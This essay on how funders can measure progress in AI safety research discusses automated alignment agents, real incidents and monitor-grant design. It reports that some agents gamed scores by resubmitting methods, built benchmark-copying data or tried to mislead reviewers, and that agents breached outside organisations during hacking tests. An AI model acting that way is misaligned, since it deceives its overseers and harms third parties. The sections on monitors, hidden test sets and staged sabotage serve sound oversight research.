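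Some agents cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but resubmission can easily make luck look like progress. If random error has a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten identical attempts will score about 4.6 points too high on average.

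The comparison with human experts has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had worked on. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

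### Whether known failures predict unknown ones

The hidden benchmark tested only for deception, so success on it shows that a repair works on new tests of the same fault. This is useful, but a funder worried about disaster also wants to know about faults that nobody has thought to test.

Chen and colleagues cite work in which training a model to behave consistently strengthened bad habits it already had, and they note that repairing one fault can worsen another. They haven't tested whether their repairs last through long later training on other tasks. Their agents work by raising a benchmark score, so they cannot repair a fault that has no benchmark. Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for several days would need much longer experiments than the 30-minute ones in this project.

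A funder could test the prediction more directly by withholding a different fault from each of ten groups of agents. Each group would try to reduce the other nine faults without seeing any test of the withheld one, which an evaluator would then measure. If the withheld fault decreased in most of the ten experiments, reducing known faults would be some evidence that unknown ones had decreased too. The evidence would still be weak, because people had already noticed all ten faults in existing models.

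*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), co-authored by Geoffrey Irving, raises a further difficulty for research that has no clear score. Some alignment work depends on judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether an argument for a system's safety is complete. AI systems doing this work could produce a convincing case with a serious error that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned, even if the AI systems had no wish to deceive them.

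The number of finished safety arguments and reviewers' confidence would both rise in that situation. One way to measure the danger is to plant errors in some arguments and record how many the reviewers find. If they miss half the planted errors, a funder has little reason to trust their approval of the other arguments.

Research on well-measured faults may soon be inexpensive. In an early experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is less reliable than the main ones because the agents were trying to raise the same Petri score. Even so, if AI can repair any fault that has a good benchmark, philanthropists will probably do more good by funding work to find new faults and build tests for them.

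### What real incidents can show

Incidents are the closest thing to outcome data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

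These cases show that agents can do real damage outside a test environment and that their developers' barriers failed. We can learn less from them about how often this happens. Both arose from companies' own hacking tests, so they are poor evidence about agents that book travel or write software for customers. It is also unclear how to count such incidents, since the attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one or as 700.

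A count also depends on what companies disclose. A tally of public incidents in June 2026 would have missed Anthropic's, some of which had already happened. The number that reaches the public is:

- published incidents = hours of use × incidents per hour × share disclosed

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use | 10 million | 100 million |
| Serious incidents per million hours | 1 | 0.5 |
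| Serious incidents | 10 | 50 |
| Share disclosed | 20% | 60% |
| Published incidents | 2 | 30 |

In this example, the agents' rate of serious incidents per hour of use halves, but the total number rises fivefold and the published count rises fifteenfold. Someone studying the agents' design would look at the hourly rate, while someone concerned with harm to the public would look at the total. Neither can use the published count without knowing the hours of use and the share of incidents disclosed. A funder that penalised companies for each disclosure would also make the data worse.

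When incidents are rare, chance also affects the yearly count. A field that averages four serious incidents a year would have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance alone, so a fall from four to two could occur without any real improvement.

Incidents are more useful for checking other measures than as a measure of progress themselves. After each one, a funder can check whether the model had passed a test that should have revealed the problem, and pay for a better test if it had. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that models would find hard to recognise as a test. A shared record of which tests missed which incidents would gradually show which tests are reliable.

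### What researchers suggested in 2025

In their survey of AI safety priorities, O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each research area. The replies they highlight are mostly about how to measure progress and don't provide a ready-made scorecard.

Respondents suggested finding hidden abilities through exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and through *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. A funder can score these exercises by the share of planted abilities that the searchers find. One respondent warned that researchers may find abilities they already suspect but miss ones they haven't imagined. The team that plants the abilities should therefore include some kinds that the searchers have never seen.

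Several respondents wanted evaluation in general to borrow from experimental psychology, where researchers check that a test measures what it claims to and control for other explanations. Studies of capability correlation have since done this kind of work. Others asked for better software, so that evaluators can run careful tests on many models. The respondent who worried that forecasting research would also help developers build more capable models implied that it would be useful to measure how much a project advances capability as a side effect.

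### Measures for an invented grant programme

Suppose a funder gives $20 million over three years to ten teams that build monitors, which are programs that watch an AI agent work and raise an alarm if it sabotages its task. The funder also sets aside $2 million for measurement.

| Measure | Who collects it | What the funder uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent and people hired | The team | Noticing projects in trouble |
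| Sabotage caught in a public set of agent runs | The team | Finding faults and comparing ideas |
| Sabotage caught in a hidden set | A contractor | Deciding which teams to renew |
| Sabotage caught in a second hidden set | Another contractor, at the end | Judging the whole programme |
| Planted sabotage caught in real use | A company that installs the monitor | Checking that the hidden tests resemble practice |

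Every monitor can raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest runs, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all sabotage but be useless. The hidden set has 200 sabotaged runs and 1,000 honest ones, and includes kinds of sabotage that don't appear in the public set. The contractor runs each team's program on its own computers once a year and returns a single score, so that a team can't improve its result by trying many versions. The contractor also tests a simple monitor, the same AI model with a short instruction to look for sabotage.

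| First-year result | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the public set | 90% | 80% |
| Caught in the hidden set | 60% | 74% |
| Caught by the simple monitor in the hidden set | 55% | 55% |
| Gap closed beyond the simple monitor | 11% | 42% |

Team A leads on the public set, probably because it has fitted its monitor to those examples. Team B leads by 14 points on the hidden set, which is about three times the standard error of the difference. The funder decided in advance to renew teams that close at least 25% of the gap, so it renews B and not A.

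In the second year, a better AI model comes out. The simple monitor now catches 80% of the sabotage in a new hidden test set, and Team B's monitor, using the same model, catches 84%. B's score has risen by ten percentage points, but its monitor now closes only 20% of the gap between the simple monitor and a perfect score. Most of the gain came from the work of the company that built the model. Under its rule, the funder stops paying for this line of work and invites B to propose a harder problem, such as detecting sabotage spread over several days.

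The funder needs the second hidden set because some of the winners it chose using the first were lucky. Chen and colleagues similarly used their hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to study further, and kept Petri for the final test.

The last check takes place at a company that uses the monitor on its own agents. Real sabotage may be too rare to measure, so the company adds 200 staged cases to the agents' ordinary work without telling the people who handle the alarms. If the monitor catches 120 of them, its detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about seven points. If it caught 84% in the hidden set, the gap would show that the hidden set is too easy or too unlike real work, and the funder should correct the set before using it to renew anyone else's funding.
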